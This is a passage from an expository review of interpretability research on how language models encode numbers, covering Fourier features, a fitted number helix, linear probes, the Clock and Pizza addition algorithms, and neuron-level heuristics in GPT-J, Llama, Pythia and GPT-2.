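The power at period 10 is identical in all three columns, but only the first has a tall spike. With $B = 50$ the formula reduces to $e(n) = 5n$, an ordinary number line. A straight line has power at every frequency, including 1/10, but no peak there. With $B = 46$ a small peak remains. The example therefore proves that power doesn't guarantee separability, but someone who looks for spikes could object that these embeddings hardly have one.

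We can answer that reply by replacing the $B$ term with a single slow wave, $B\cos(2\pi n/1000)$, which has power only at the frequencies 1/1000 and 999/1000. The frequencies on either side of 1/10 then have no power, so the spike at period 10 is unmistakable. But if $B$ is large enough, the slow wave alone determines the order of the numbers along the line, and the last digits are as mixed as before.

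Both versions of the example work only if the last digit and the rest of the number share one direction. In a summary for a wider audience, Fu and colleagues describe $A$ and $B$ as vectors on independent axes, but then the example would fail, because a probe could measure along a direction that $B$ doesn't affect and recover the last digit perfectly, however large $B$ was. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so only an experiment can show whether the rest of the embedding obscures the periodic part in this way.

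### Four tables with the same spikes

Fu and colleagues compared three networks trained on the same 10 billion tokens of educational web text, all with Llama 3's tokenizer. The first was a Transformer, and the second was a Gated DeltaNet, a recent design that replaces attention with a running memory of the text. The third was an LSTM, a 1997 design that also reads text one token at a time. They added a fourth embedding table, built without a network, that represents each number with one value, its frequency in the training text.

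They scored the probes with Cohen's kappa, because raw accuracy isn't comparable between periods. A guess is right half the time for odd or even but only a tenth of the time for the last digit. Statisticians use kappa to measure how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce. For $T$ classes of equal size it is

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{accuracy} - 1/T}{1 - 1/T}$$

All four tables have spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10. At period 10, the probes scored 85% on the Transformer and 78% on the Gated DeltaNet, but close to zero (chance) on the LSTM and the raw frequencies. The Transformer's 85% means its probe got about 87% of last digits right. At period 2, the probes scored 96% on the Transformer and 95% on the Gated DeltaNet, and were again at chance on the other two tables.

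The raw frequencies' failure is less surprising than the LSTM's. They give each number only one value, so a linear classifier can only cut a line into intervals, which is the same problem as in the counterexample. The LSTM's embeddings have 1,024 dimensions, as many as the Transformer's, and even more power at period 10.

With 1,024 dimensions and only 1,000 numbers, a linear boundary can fit almost any labeling of the numbers, including a random one. Fu and colleagues therefore trained each probe on 900 numbers, tested it on the other 100, and averaged the results over 30 runs. The LSTM's score of zero means that the boundaries the probes learned did not generalize to the test numbers. This differs slightly from the counterexample, where no boundary fits even the training numbers.

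The scatter matrices show what went wrong. The best ratio of between-class to within-class variance that any single direction offers is the largest eigenvalue of $S_W^{-1}S_B$. Call this ratio $\rho$, and call the within-class variances in the widest and the narrowest direction $v_{\max}$ and $v_{\min}$. The harmonic power limits $\rho$ only loosely:

$$\frac{\Phi_T}{(T-1)\,N\,v_{\max}} \;\le\; \rho \;\le\; \frac{\Phi_T}{N\,v_{\min}}$$

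In the LSTM, $v_{\max}$ is 8,569 times $v_{\min}$, so at period 10 the two limits differ by a factor of about 77,000. The LSTM's actual ratio was about a hundredth of the Transformer's. Its spectrum also closely resembles that of the raw frequencies, and Fu and colleagues suggest that its number embeddings record little more than how common each number is. Training experiments are the way to find out why some networks separate the classes and others do not.

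A low score on a linear probe doesn't prove that the information is missing. The same Transformer scored 63.5% at period 5, which is about 71% accuracy and lower than its accuracy at period 10. But a number's last digit determines its remainder after division by 5, so reducing the period-10 probe's answers to remainders by 5 would give the right answer at least 87% of the time. A linear probe can't make that conversion from a period-10 circle alone, because it has to put 2 and 7 in the same class, and they are at opposite points on that circle. It also needs a sufficiently clear circle of period 5.

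### Eight pretrained models

The three networks have only about 300 million parameters each, so Fu and colleagues also ran the linear probe on the number embeddings of eight published models. The table gives kappa in percent.

| Model | Parameters | 2 | 5 | 10 | 3 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 99.4 | 98.5 | 99.9 | −3.5 | −9.4 | −6.9 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 99.8 | 98.4 | 99.4 | −10.4 | −12.8 | −8.7 |
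| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.3 billion | 100.0 | 99.7 | 99.8 | 34.3 | −7.1 | −2.9 |
| Mamba 2.8B | 2.8 billion | 99.8 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.4 | 5.7 | 30.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.2 billion | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 73.7 | −10.1 | −1.1 |
| Falcon-Mamba 7B | 7 billion | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 48.5 | −8.1 | 3.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 | −10.2 | 10.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 100.0 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 98.8 | 84.4 | 92.0 |

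Remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 can be read almost perfectly from all eight models, which range from GPT-2 to one more than 5,000 times its size. The LSTM's failure is therefore not typical of the models people use. These eight have separable classes as well as spikes in their spectra, which is much stronger agreement than a shared spectrum alone.

The models differ on the other remainders. Remainders after division by 7 are readable only in DeepSeek-V3. Remainders after division by 3 can be read almost perfectly in Mamba 2.8B, Llama 3 8B and DeepSeek-V3, but only at chance in both GPT-2 models. Size doesn't fully explain the differences, because Falcon-Mamba scores half as high as the smaller Mamba 2.8B.

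The results for 3 also show that these embeddings contain more than the four circles of the helix. A wave of period 2, 5, 10 or 100 has nearly the same average over the numbers that leave remainder 0 after division by 3 as over those that leave 1 or 2, so a linear probe can barely use it to tell the remainders apart. The embeddings of Llama 3 8B must therefore have some further regularity that lets a probe distinguish them.

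Several scores for 7 are clearly below zero, so the probes did worse than guessing. This is probably because numbers of similar size have similar embeddings. A probe that wasn't trained on 42 will tend to classify it like 41 and 43, neither of which has the same remainder.

Embeddings can contain the information needed to find a remainder even when the score is below zero. The wave probe in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* identified all but four of the 1,000 numbers from Llama 3 1B's embeddings. Knowing that a number is 486 is enough to work out its remainder after division by 7. But the smaller models' embeddings aren't arranged so that a linear probe can read that remainder directly.

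All eight models have single tokens for hundreds of numbers, so the table shows strong agreement among multi-digit tokenizers. It doesn't cover single-digit tokenizers, whose ten number embeddings can't be tested this way.

### Numbers of more than one token

A model can get around this limit in its hidden states, where it can combine several tokens. The next table gives the scores, again kappa in percent, from Fu and colleagues' test on the last token of numbers up to 999,999. It covers all of these models except DeepSeek-V3.

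| Model | 2 | 5 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 98.1 | −1.2 |
| GPT-2 XL | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.0 | −1.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 99.7 | 97.7 | 98.1 | 96.3 | 88.4 | −0.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 99.8 | 99.0 | 99.1 | 98.4 | 92.1 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.3 | 99.1 | 99.1 | 98.5 | 92.1 | −0.5 |
| Mamba 2.8B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.7 | 2.7 |
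| Falcon-Mamba 7B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 92.7 | −0.4 |

The scores for 2, 5 and 10 are easy to get, because the last token always contains the last digit. *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (2026) shows that probes can get such scores from a network that has learned nothing. In its experiments with numbers in base 8, probes read the remainders for 2, 4 and 8 perfectly from a network with random weights, and even from the raw digits. Probes also read remainders of this kind well above chance from an untrained Pythia model. Only properties that depend on several digits distinguished the trained network from the random one.

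For the Llama models, the same objection applies to the larger periods, because the last token holds the last three digits of a six-digit number and the last two of a five-digit one. If the test numbers were spread evenly up to 999,999, about 90% of them had six digits and 99% had at least five. A probe that used only the last token would then score about 90% for period 1,000 and 99% for period 100. The Llama models score 88% to 92% for period 1,000 and 96% to 99% for period 100, so their results are not evidence that the hidden state combines tokens.

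GPT-2 provides better evidence because the last token of a number often contains fewer than three digits. The high scores for 1,000 therefore suggest that the two GPT-2 models carry forward digits from earlier tokens. A similar experiment on Gemma 2 or Qwen should include an untrained copy of the model for comparison.

### Readable information that a model may not use

Separable classes would let a model use remainders in its calculations, but they don't show that it does. Information can stay in a network because nothing removes it. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), researchers trained networks on language tasks that either did or didn't require a property such as the tense of a verb. Probes detected the property about equally well in both cases.

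A model can even output a wrong answer while holding the right one in readable form. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which the model had to pick the right value from several competing ones. On the trials it got wrong, a probe on the last layer still identified the correct value 74% of the time, 37 times the chance rate.

Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, looked for this gap in arithmetic. They gave additions and multiplications of numbers up to 99 to the three models in which Kantamneni and Tegmark had found the helix. They searched five layers at the equals sign for 108 quantities, such as the last digit of the answer or the carry. In 89% of the combinations of model, layer and quantity, the hidden states varied with the quantity's value more than chance would explain. This is a weaker test than accuracy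 on held-out numbers.

They then fitted curves such as circles and helices to the states, and tested 1,330 cases by replacing the part of the hidden state along the curve's directions with its average. In about 42% of cases, this changed the score of the correct answer noticeably more than doing the same to random directions. In 81%, the curve could be traced to a related quantity. For instance, 3 × 7 determines the last digit of 23 × 17, so a curve that seems to represent the digit may instead represent that smaller product. Only 46 cases met all the criteria for a curve that represents its own quantity and affects the answer. This count is conservative because the thresholds were strict, and a quantity could still matter at a token position other than the equals sign.

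A model can also have two circles that are equally easy to find but compute with only one of them. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model represents the months on a circle of 12, but it apparently doesn't find the answer by moving six steps around that circle. At the position where it produces its answer, it combines the two inputs at layer 18, and probes found no reliable circle of months there until layers 22 to 25.

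At layer 18, the model computes the ordinary sum 6 + 8 = 14, which later layers convert to February. When Feucht and colleagues moved the relevant part of the hidden state into a plain addition prompt, the model tended to output 14, or sometimes 114. They also trained probes for periods such as 2, 5 and 10 on additions alone, then used the directions the probes learned to change the sum in the month questions. The model's answers shifted to the matching months, but only when the periodic signal was amplified to ten times its normal strength.

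## Interventions on the number helix in GPT-J, Pythia and Llama

The idea that a network can add by moving around a circle comes from work on much smaller models. Researchers trained these models only on clock arithmetic, then examined their internals to see how they computed the answers.

### The Clock and the Pizza

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer Transformer to add modulo 113. The count returns to 0 after 112, so 100 + 20 gives 7. Each number had its own token, so the network never saw digits. It soon memorized the 30% of possible pairs it was trained on, but it failed on the others for about 10,000 passes through the data. Its accuracy on those then rose to almost 100%.

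The network was small enough for Nanda and colleagues to read its method from the weights. For a frequency $w = 2\pi k/113$, the embedding of a number $a$ contains $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$, the coordinates of a point on a circle. The later parts of the network combine the points for $a$ and $b$ with the school formulas for the sum of two angles:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$
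$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

Each candidate answer $c$ then gets a score of $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which is highest for the right answer. On a single circle, the right answer scores 1 and the runner-up 0.998, so the network adds up the scores from five circles with different frequencies. Only the right answer scores highest on all five. When Nanda and colleagues removed these five frequencies, the network did no better than guessing. Removing all the others instead slightly improved its performance.

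The periods of the five circles range from about 2.2 to 8.1 numbers and are unrelated to 10. Adding angles works with any period, in both ordinary addition and clock arithmetic. So if language models use periods of 2, 5 and 10, the reason must be how people write numbers, not the method itself.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks modulo 59. A network with ordinary attention learned the method above, which they named the Clock. A network whose attention they had fixed at a constant learned a different one, the Pizza. The Clock has to multiply a coordinate of $a$ by a coordinate of $b$, and attention can do this. With constant attention, the network can only average the two points. Their midpoint is

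$$\cos\!\left(\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\left(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

The second bracket is a direction from the center of the circle. It depends only on $a+b$, so the midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the center. The network has to compute which line a midpoint is on, or which slice of the pizza it falls in. An MLP can do this with absolute values, which are easier for it to compute than products.

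The factor in front causes trouble when $a$ and $b$ are on opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour clock, 1 is opposite 7 and 2 is opposite 8. Both midpoints are at the center, although the sums are 8 and 10. The scores for a candidate $c$ reflect this weakness:

$$\text{Clock: } \cos(w(a+b-c)) \qquad\quad \text{Pizza: } \left|\cos\!\left(\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

In a Pizza network, the right answer scores lower when the two numbers are further apart on the circle, while in a Clock network the distance makes no difference. Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell their networks apart. In the network with constant attention, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores from a single circle, and the Clock formula about 75%. Small changes in a network's width or the strength of its attention could switch it from one method to the other,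 and many networks ran several imperfect versions of the Pizza method in parallel.

Both methods start with two numbers on a circle and end with their sum on a circle, so finding circles in a language model isn't enough to tell which method it uses.

### Size and last digits in GPT-2 XL

Ordinary addition doesn't wrap around, so a language model could in principle add without representing numbers on circles. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024), Zhou, Fu and colleagues looked for such circles in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. After they fine-tuned it on sums of two numbers up to 260, in wordings such as "Put together 15 and 93", it solved 99.7% of new problems.

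"Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition" studies GPT-2-XL fine-tuned on addition. It converts the output of each attention and MLP layer into scores for the numbers 0 to 520, then applies the Fourier transform to those scores. Some layers raised the scores of all numbers close to the right answer, while others raised every number that had the same remainder as the answer when divided by a small number such as 2. When the answer was 108, for example, the MLP in layer 33 favored all even numbers. The strongest high-frequency components had periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10.

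Zhou and colleagues filtered these waves out of the outputs to test whether the model needs them. They set the cutoff at a period of about 10.4, so periods 2, 5 and 10 count as fast and period 100 counts as slow. The table gives the model's accuracy after each change.

| Waves removed | From attention only | From MLPs only | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Fast | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

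The errors fit the idea that slow waves carry size and fast waves carry the last digit. Without slow waves in the MLPs, the model's answers had the right last digit but were off by amounts such as 10, 50 or 100. Without fast waves in attention, they were off by less than 6. The MLPs therefore mainly supply the size of the answer, and attention mainly supplies its remainders. The division isn't strict, since accuracy is 78.4% when the fast waves are removed from attention alone and 27.1% when they are removed from the MLPs too.

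Zhou and colleagues also trained the same network on addition from random starting weights. It reached 94.4% accuracy, with no spikes in its embeddings or outputs, and its answers were never off by more than 2. A smaller network, GPT-2 small, reached only 54% from random weights, but 100% in all five runs when it started with frozen number embeddings from pretraining. The pretrained embeddings clearly help, but their periods are not the only way they differ from random ones. They also place numbers of similar size close together.

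Models can therefore learn periodic embeddings from text, and these embeddings can then help with arithmetic. Zhou and colleagues found waves with the same periods in the outputs of GPT-J and Phi-2 when they gave the models four worked examples and no fine-tuning, but they ran the filtering experiment only on GPT-2 XL.

### Fitting a helix to hidden states

Kantamneni and Tegmark intervened on models that nobody had fine-tuned for addition, and they started from the numbers being added instead of the scores for the answer. Their test set was all 10,000 problems $a + b$ with both numbers between 0 and 99. They model the hidden state at the token for $a$ as

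$$h_a^l = C\,B(a)^{T}$$

$$B(a) = \Big[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{2},\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{5},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{5},\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{10},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{10},\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{100},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{100}\Big]$$

$B(a)$ is a list of nine values calculated from $a$ alone. The matrix $C$, which differs from layer to layer, turns them into a vector as long as the hidden state. The formula describes four circles that share one axis, the line for $a$. With a single circle, it would describe an ordinary helix, like the thread of a screw. For whole numbers, $\sin(\pi a)$ is always zero, so the circle of period 2 is only two points, one for even numbers and one for odd.

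To find $C$ for each layer, Kantamneni and Tegmark reduced the hidden states to their 100 main directions of variation. They then used linear regression to find the coefficients that best reproduce these reduced states from $B(a)$, and mapped the result back to the hidden states' original dimension.

The pair chose the periods partly by judgment. GPT-J's hidden states after the first layer have spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10. Slow waves are harder to identify, and they chose 100 because it was strong and people write numbers in base 10. The spike at period 2 appears when they take the Fourier transform over 360 numbers but not 361. This is probably because a table with an odd number of rows has no frequency of exactly 1/2, so the power divides between the nearest two. They kept period 2 because it improved the results of the interventions.

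### Patching the fitted helix into GPT-J

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark turned to activation patching, but put in the formula's output instead of a stored hidden state. Suppose GPT-J is working on 52 + 48. They replace the hidden state at 52 with the helix's value for 37, and measure how much the score of 85, the answer to 37 + 48, goes up:

$$LD = \text{score}_{\text{patched}}(85) - \text{score}_{\text{unpatched}}(85)$$

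They averaged this difference across 100 pairs of problems that the model gets right. For comparison, they patched in the true hidden state for 37, which gives the full effect. They also tried three other summaries of the state, each with about nine parts: its nine main directions of variation (PCA), the four circles without the line, and a polynomial in $a$ up to $a^9$.

They ran the same test on five other tasks. The table shows the effect in GPT-J at the layer where each method works best.

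| Task | True state | Helix | Circles only | PCA | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a + b$ | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| $a - 23$ | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| $a$ divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| $a \times 1.5$ | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| remainder of $a$ after division by 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| solve $x - a = 0$ | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

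For addition, the helix recovers 86% of the full effect, PCA 74% and the polynomial 37%. A polynomial of degree 9 can change direction at most eight times, while a wave of period 10 turns about 20 times between 0 and 99. The polynomial's poor result is therefore good evidence that GPT-J uses the repeating parts of the representation.

The evidence for the line is much weaker. Without the line, the circles still reach 6.83, because the circle of period 100 already gives every number from 0 to 99 its own position. These problems can't show how much a model relies on the line when it adds larger numbers.

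The helix does worse than PCA on division, on multiplication by 1.5, and on $x - a = 0$, where GPT-J only has to repeat $a$. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the hidden states probably contain further structure that the model uses for these tasks. Fu and colleagues' results for remainders after division by 3 suggest the same for Llama 3 8B.

Several controls support the result for addition:

- The helix still beat PCA when they fitted it on 80% of the numbers and patched in values for the other 20%.
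- A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect on the answer, so the formula isn't flexible enough to fit any arrangement.
- Removing the helix's directions from the hidden state damaged addition about as much as removing the whole state.
- The results also held for the second number, $b$.

In another check, they fitted a circle of period 100 to the numbers that don't end in 3, then looked at where the numbers ending in 3 fell on it. Most landed roughly in the right place. For instance, 93 fell between 89 and 95.

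These controls make it unlikely that the circles are an accident of fitting, but they don't show that 2, 5, 10 and 100 are the only periods GPT-J uses. Kantamneni and Tegmark compared combinations of these four periods only with one another. Their formula also omits the wave of period 2.5 that Zhou and colleagues found in the outputs of several models, including GPT-J. This wave is a harmonic of period 10, so the models may represent the last digit more sharply than a circle of period 10 alone would.

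### 37 + 48 on four circles

On a circle of period $T$, the number $a$ is at an angle of $360° \times a/T$. To add two numbers, the Clock adds their angles and drops any full turns.

| Period | Angle of 37 | Angle of 48 | Sum of the angles | What it says about the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 0° | 180° | odd |
| 5 | 144° | 216° | 360° = 0° | a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 252° | 288° | 540° = 180° | ends in 5 |
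| 100 | 133.2° | 172.8° | 306° | ends in 85 |

On the circle of period 100, 84 and 86 are only 3.6° away from the correct sum, 85, so a little noise in the hidden state could change the answer. The circles with shorter periods separate these neighbors. If each circle scores a candidate by the cosine of its angular distance from the sum, and all four circles count equally, 85 scores 4, while 84 and 86 score about 1.1. Among the other numbers below 100, 75 and 95 score highest, at 3.8 each, and GPT-J's wrong answers are indeed most often off by 10.

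A model that added numbers using only a straight line would have to place them on it extremely precisely. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's hidden states for 0 to 99, with an $R^2$ of 0.997. For answers below 100, adding numbers' positions on this line gave the right result less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J itself was right more than 80% of the time. They suggest that the circles protect the model against small errors in its representations.

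The four circles still can't distinguish 85 from 185, because both numbers are at the same place on all of them. Almost half of the 10,000 problems have answers of 100 or more, so the model needs something else, such as the line. GPT-J may also use a circle with a period of 200, which would put 85 and 185 on opposite sides. Kantamneni and Tegmark often found this period in individual neurons' effects on the scores. The same ambiguity may explain why Llama sometimes output 114 instead of 14 when Feucht and colleagues moved a sum from a month question into an addition prompt.

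### How GPT-J gets from two helices to one

Kantamneni and Tegmark traced the calculation in GPT-J through its 28 layers and divided it into four stages.

| Stage | Where | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | tokens of $a$ and $b$ | the hidden states represent each number as a helix |
| 2 | attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14 | the heads copy both helices to the last token |
| 3 | MLPs in layers 14 to 18, with a few attention heads | they build a helix for $a + b$ |
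| 4 | MLPs in layers 19 to 27, with a few attention heads | they turn that helix into scores for the answer |

The main evidence for the third stage is that a helix for $a+b$ fits the hidden state at the last token. In some layers, patching in the helix's nine parts worked better than patching in the hidden state's 27 main directions of variation.

Attention heads are the parallel units that make up each attention step. GPT-J has 448 of them, and patching 20 restored 84% of the effect of patching all. Kantamneni and Tegmark classed 11 of the 20 as heads that carry the helices for $a$ and $b$ to the last token, five as heads that pass the finished sum on to the scores, and four as heads that do some of both.

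The MLPs matter more, and 11 of the 28 account for 95% of their total effect. Path patching, which changes the signal along one route and leaves the others alone, separated each MLP's direct effect on the scores from its effect through later layers. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 worked mostly through later layers, and their outputs matched the helix for $a+b$ more and more closely. From layer 19 on, the MLPs affected the scores more directly.

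The inputs to single neurons change at the same point. When Kantamneni and Tegmark left the most influential 1% of neurons (4,587) unchanged and fixed the rest at their average values, GPT-J still solved 80% of the problems. They modeled the input to each of these influential neurons as a combination of linear and periodic functions of $a$, $b$ and $a+b$. Replacing the real inputs with these formulas preserved about 75% of the neurons' performance. Up to layer 18, the neurons respond mainly to the periodic functions of $a$ and $b$, and from layer 19 on, mainly to those of $a+b$.

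The missing piece is how the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 turn two helices into one. To see why this is difficult, take the last digits of 37 and 48. On the circle of period 10, 7 is at $(-0.31, -0.95)$ and 8 is at $(0.31, -0.95)$. Simply adding these points gives $(0, -1.90)$, which is at 270°, the position of a number halfway between 7 and 8. The right position for the sum is 180°. The Clock gets there by multiplying the coordinates:

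$$\cos 540° = (-0.31)(0.31) - (-0.95)(-0.95) \approx -1$$

The Pizza would instead keep the sum of the points and double its angle, since twice 270° is 540°, the same position as 180°. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that GPT-J multiplies sines and cosines, but they couldn't isolate this step in the model. They also say the Clock could be one of several methods working together.

The evidence that GPT-J uses circles to add is stronger than the evidence that it uses the Clock. Kantamneni and Tegmark observed two numbers on circles, followed by their sum on circles, and this would look much the same if the MLPs used the Pizza. Zhong and colleagues' test could help here, because a Pizza on the circle of period 10 should give the right answer a lower score when the two numbers' last digits are five apart. Kantamneni and Tegmark don't report this test for GPT-J.

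Their account also differs from Zhou and colleagues' account of GPT-2 XL, in which attention seemed to supply most of the remainders. In GPT-J, the MLPs build the whole sum. The two models may really differ, and one had been fine-tuned, but the methods could also explain the conflict. Zhou and colleagues measured what each part of the model adds to the scores. By that measure, GPT-J's late attention heads would also seem to compute remainders, although they pass on a sum that the MLPs have already computed.

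### Why Llama's sum fits the helix less well

The helix for the numbers being added also appears in Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. In both models, patching in the fitted helix or circles worked better than the alternatives for most numbers of parameters in the fit. Patching in the helix for the answer worked well in Pythia, but it had a weaker effect on Llama's answers than on those of GPT-J and Pythia.

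Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that Llama's gated MLPs are responsible. In an ordinary MLP, each neuron takes one reading of the hidden state and passes it through a fixed curve $\sigma$. In a gated MLP, each neuron takes two readings and multiplies them ($\circ$ stands for multiplication entry by entry):

$$\text{ordinary: } \sigma(xW_{\text{up}})\,W_{\text{down}} \qquad\quad \text{gated: } \big(\sigma(xW_{\text{gate}}) \circ xW_{\text{in}}\big)\,W_{\text{out}}$$

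Gating could well lead a model to learn a different method, but there is no obvious reason to expect it to weaken the helix for the answer. The Clock requires multiplication, which gating provides and which is hard to do with an ordinary MLP, so gated MLPs should, if anything, make the Clock easier to learn.

The three models also differ in many other ways.

| | GPT-J | Pythia-6.9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
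|---|---|---|---|
| MLPs | ordinary | ordinary | gated |
| Sums correct | 80.5% | 77.2% | 98.0% |
| Single tokens for numbers | 0 to 361, then with gaps | 0 to 557, then with gaps | 0 to 999 |
| Training text | the Pile | the Pile | Meta's own collection |
| Instruction before the sum | "Output ONLY a number." | "Output ONLY a number." | "The following is a correct addition problem." |
| Helix for $a$ and $b$ | yes | yes | yes |
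| Helix for $a + b$ | strong | strong | weaker |

In every row where the models differ in kind, Llama differs from both GPT-J and Pythia. The research group EleutherAI trained GPT-J and Pythia on the same public collection of text, the Pile, using a few hundred billion tokens for each, while Llama was trained on about 15 trillion. With only three models, any of these differences could explain the result as well as gating does.

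Llama's higher accuracy can't directly distort the patching results, because the experiments used only problems that each model gets right. But Llama is right 98% of the time, so it may have learned methods that the other two models lack. Any single description of its answer would then be less complete.

The tokenizer can't have affected how the models read these problems, because all three have a single token for every number up to 198. It could still have mattered during training. Llama learned its number tokens partly as three-digit pieces of longer numbers, while GPT-J and Pythia saw long numbers split irregularly. Testing a gated model with an irregular tokenizer would help separate the effect of gating from that of the tokenizer.

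Feucht and colleagues' study of Llama 3.1 8B is the most direct check on the gating explanation. They found that the MLP in layer 18 performs much of the computation for addition, and that only 28 of its roughly 14,000 neurons matter greatly. Switching off these 28 lowered Llama's accuracy on addition from 94.6% to 24.1%, while switching off all the others in that MLP lowered it only to 86.4%.

The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The activations in each group repeat with that group's period as the sum increases, and the neurons write to a circle of the same period. For 18 + 4, for example, the outputs of each group's neurons add up to an arrow that points roughly to 22 on that group's circle. When Feucht and colleagues switched off only the two neurons with period 2, Llama's predictions shifted toward neighboring numbers, which are odd when the answer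 is even.

Llama therefore represents the sum on circles, even though Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix describes it less well. This may be partly because the helix has no circles of period 20 or 50, whereas in GPT-J the neurons' main periods were the four in the formula. A simple test would be to refit Llama's answer with six periods, adding 20 and 50. However, Feucht and colleagues' list of periods isn't entirely independent. Slow waves were hard to tell apart in Llama too, and Feucht and colleagues picked 50 and 100 partly because these periods suit base 10.

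They also found neurons that use gating as the Clock would require. In questions about hours, 17 of the 28 neurons multiply a reading that depends mainly on the starting time by one that depends mainly on the number of hours to add. In plain addition, both readings depend on both numbers. Their product still contains the terms that the Clock needs, along with others that it doesn't, so the pattern neither confirms the Clock nor rules it out.

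The calculation broadly matches the one in GPT-J. In both models, attention brings the two numbers to the last token, MLPs in the middle layers combine them, and later layers produce the answer. Feucht and colleagues caution that their detailed findings may hold only for Llama 3.1 8B. Some of their results also varied by question. For example, changing the circles worked well for the question about seven months after January but largely failed for the one about three months after January.

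Kumar and colleagues intervened only at the equals sign, so their experiments can't confirm or refute the helix for the numbers being added. They also don't identify which parts of a model produce the curves they found. They treat Fourier features and neurons that follow simple rules as two possible ways to produce the same shape, so evidence for the bag of heuristics need not be evidence against the helix.

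All the problems in Kantamneni and Tegmark's study used numbers from 0 to 99 and had single-token answers. GPT-J's representation changes abruptly at 100, which they take as a sign that it represents three-digit numbers in a different space. Restricting the numbers to two digits makes the three models easier to compare, but it also removes most of the difference between their tokenizers. The agreement on the helix for $a$ and $b$ shows that models with different vocabularies can use the same circles when each number is one token. It isn't evidence about models that tokenize each digit separately, such as Gemma 2.

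## Evidence from single neurons for a bag of heuristics

Kantamneni and Tegmark first studied the shape of the hidden states, then the neurons. A few months earlier, in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had started from the neurons of much the same models and reached a different conclusion. In their account, the models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a single procedure. Many neurons each follow a simple rule, such as "the answer is between 150 and 180", and slightly raise the scores of the answers that fit. The right answer usually gets the highest score because more rules favor it than any other number.

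### From the whole model to 200 neurons per layer

Nikankin and colleagues studied Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, without fine-tuning them or giving them worked examples. Each prompt had four tokens, such as 226, −, 68 and =. Both numbers were between 0 and 300, and the answer was always a single token. The models differed greatly in accuracy on these problems.

| Model | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
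|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 97% | 96% | 84% | 92% |
| Llama 3 70B | 97% | 99% | 99% | 73% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 30% | 4% | 27% | 75% |
| GPT-J | 23% | 9% | 46% | 64% |

The search for a mechanism used only problems that the model solves. Llama 3 8B solves nearly all the problems, but Pythia solves one subtraction in 25. The division scores of the two older models are less impressive than they look, because half of the division answers round down to 0. GPT-J solved 80.5% of additions in Kantamneni and Tegmark's tests, which used numbers up to 99 and put an instruction before the sum.

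To find the circuit, Nikankin and colleagues patched one attention head or MLP at a time. For example, they could run the model on 226 − 68 but replace one head's output with its output for 21 + 17. Call the original answer $r$ (158) and the other answer $r'$ (38). They measured the effect as

$$E = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{P^*(r')}{P(r')} + \frac{P(r)}{P^*(r)}\right) - 1$$

where $P$ is a token's probability before the patch and $P^*$ its probability afterwards. The effect is zero if the patch changes nothing, and large if it makes 38 much more likely or 158 much less likely.

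In Llama 3 8B, most MLPs mattered but very few attention heads did. Three heads were important for all four operations, one each for copying the first number, the second number and the operator to the equals sign. The first MLP mattered at the numbers and the operator, and the MLPs in the second half of the model mattered at the equals sign. Linear probes could read the answer accurately only at the equals sign, and only from layer 16 of 32 onward.

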